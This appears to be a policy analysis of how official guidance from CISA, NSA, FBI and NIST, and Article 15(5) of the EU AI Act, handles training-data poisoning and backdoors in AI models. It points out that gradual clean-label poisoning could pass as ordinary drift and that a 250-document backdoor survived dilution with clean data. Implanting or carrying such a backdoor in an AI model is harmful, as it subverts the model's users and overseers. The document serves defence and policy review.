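None of the main official texts treats data validation as sufficient. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (May 2025) announced joint guidance and encouraged defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure to review it. The guidance recommends provenance records, hashes, signatures and access controls alongside anomaly detection and data filtering. It also advises organisations not to use web-crawled data they can't examine properly until some system of trust exists.

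NSA, CISA and FBI acknowledge the limits of filtering, calling it "a best-effort endeavor", and warn that people may miss subtle edits that look valid but affect a model. But some of their other advice is poorly suited to clean-label poisoning. They suggest that slow changes in data or performance probably indicate ordinary drift, while sudden, dramatic ones are more likely to indicate an attack. Anyone following that rule would mistake gradual poisoning for ordinary drift.

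The agencies also recommend adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned samples. This can help against some attacks, but it didn't stop the 250-document backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested.

NIST calls targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging" to defend against. It lists access controls, data sanitization and validation, and records of provenance and integrity as ways to reduce some of the risk. For backdoors, it says sanitization works better when the attacker controls a large share of the data and less well against stealthy attacks. Because NIST's report is a taxonomy, it doesn't require anyone to adopt these measures.

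Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to resist attempts by outsiders to change how they behave. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data or on pretrained components. A provider that only validated incoming data would do little to meet the requirements to respond to and resolve attacks. The article names no specific technique, and "where appropriate" leaves room for argument about how much a particular system needs.

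These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed them for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.
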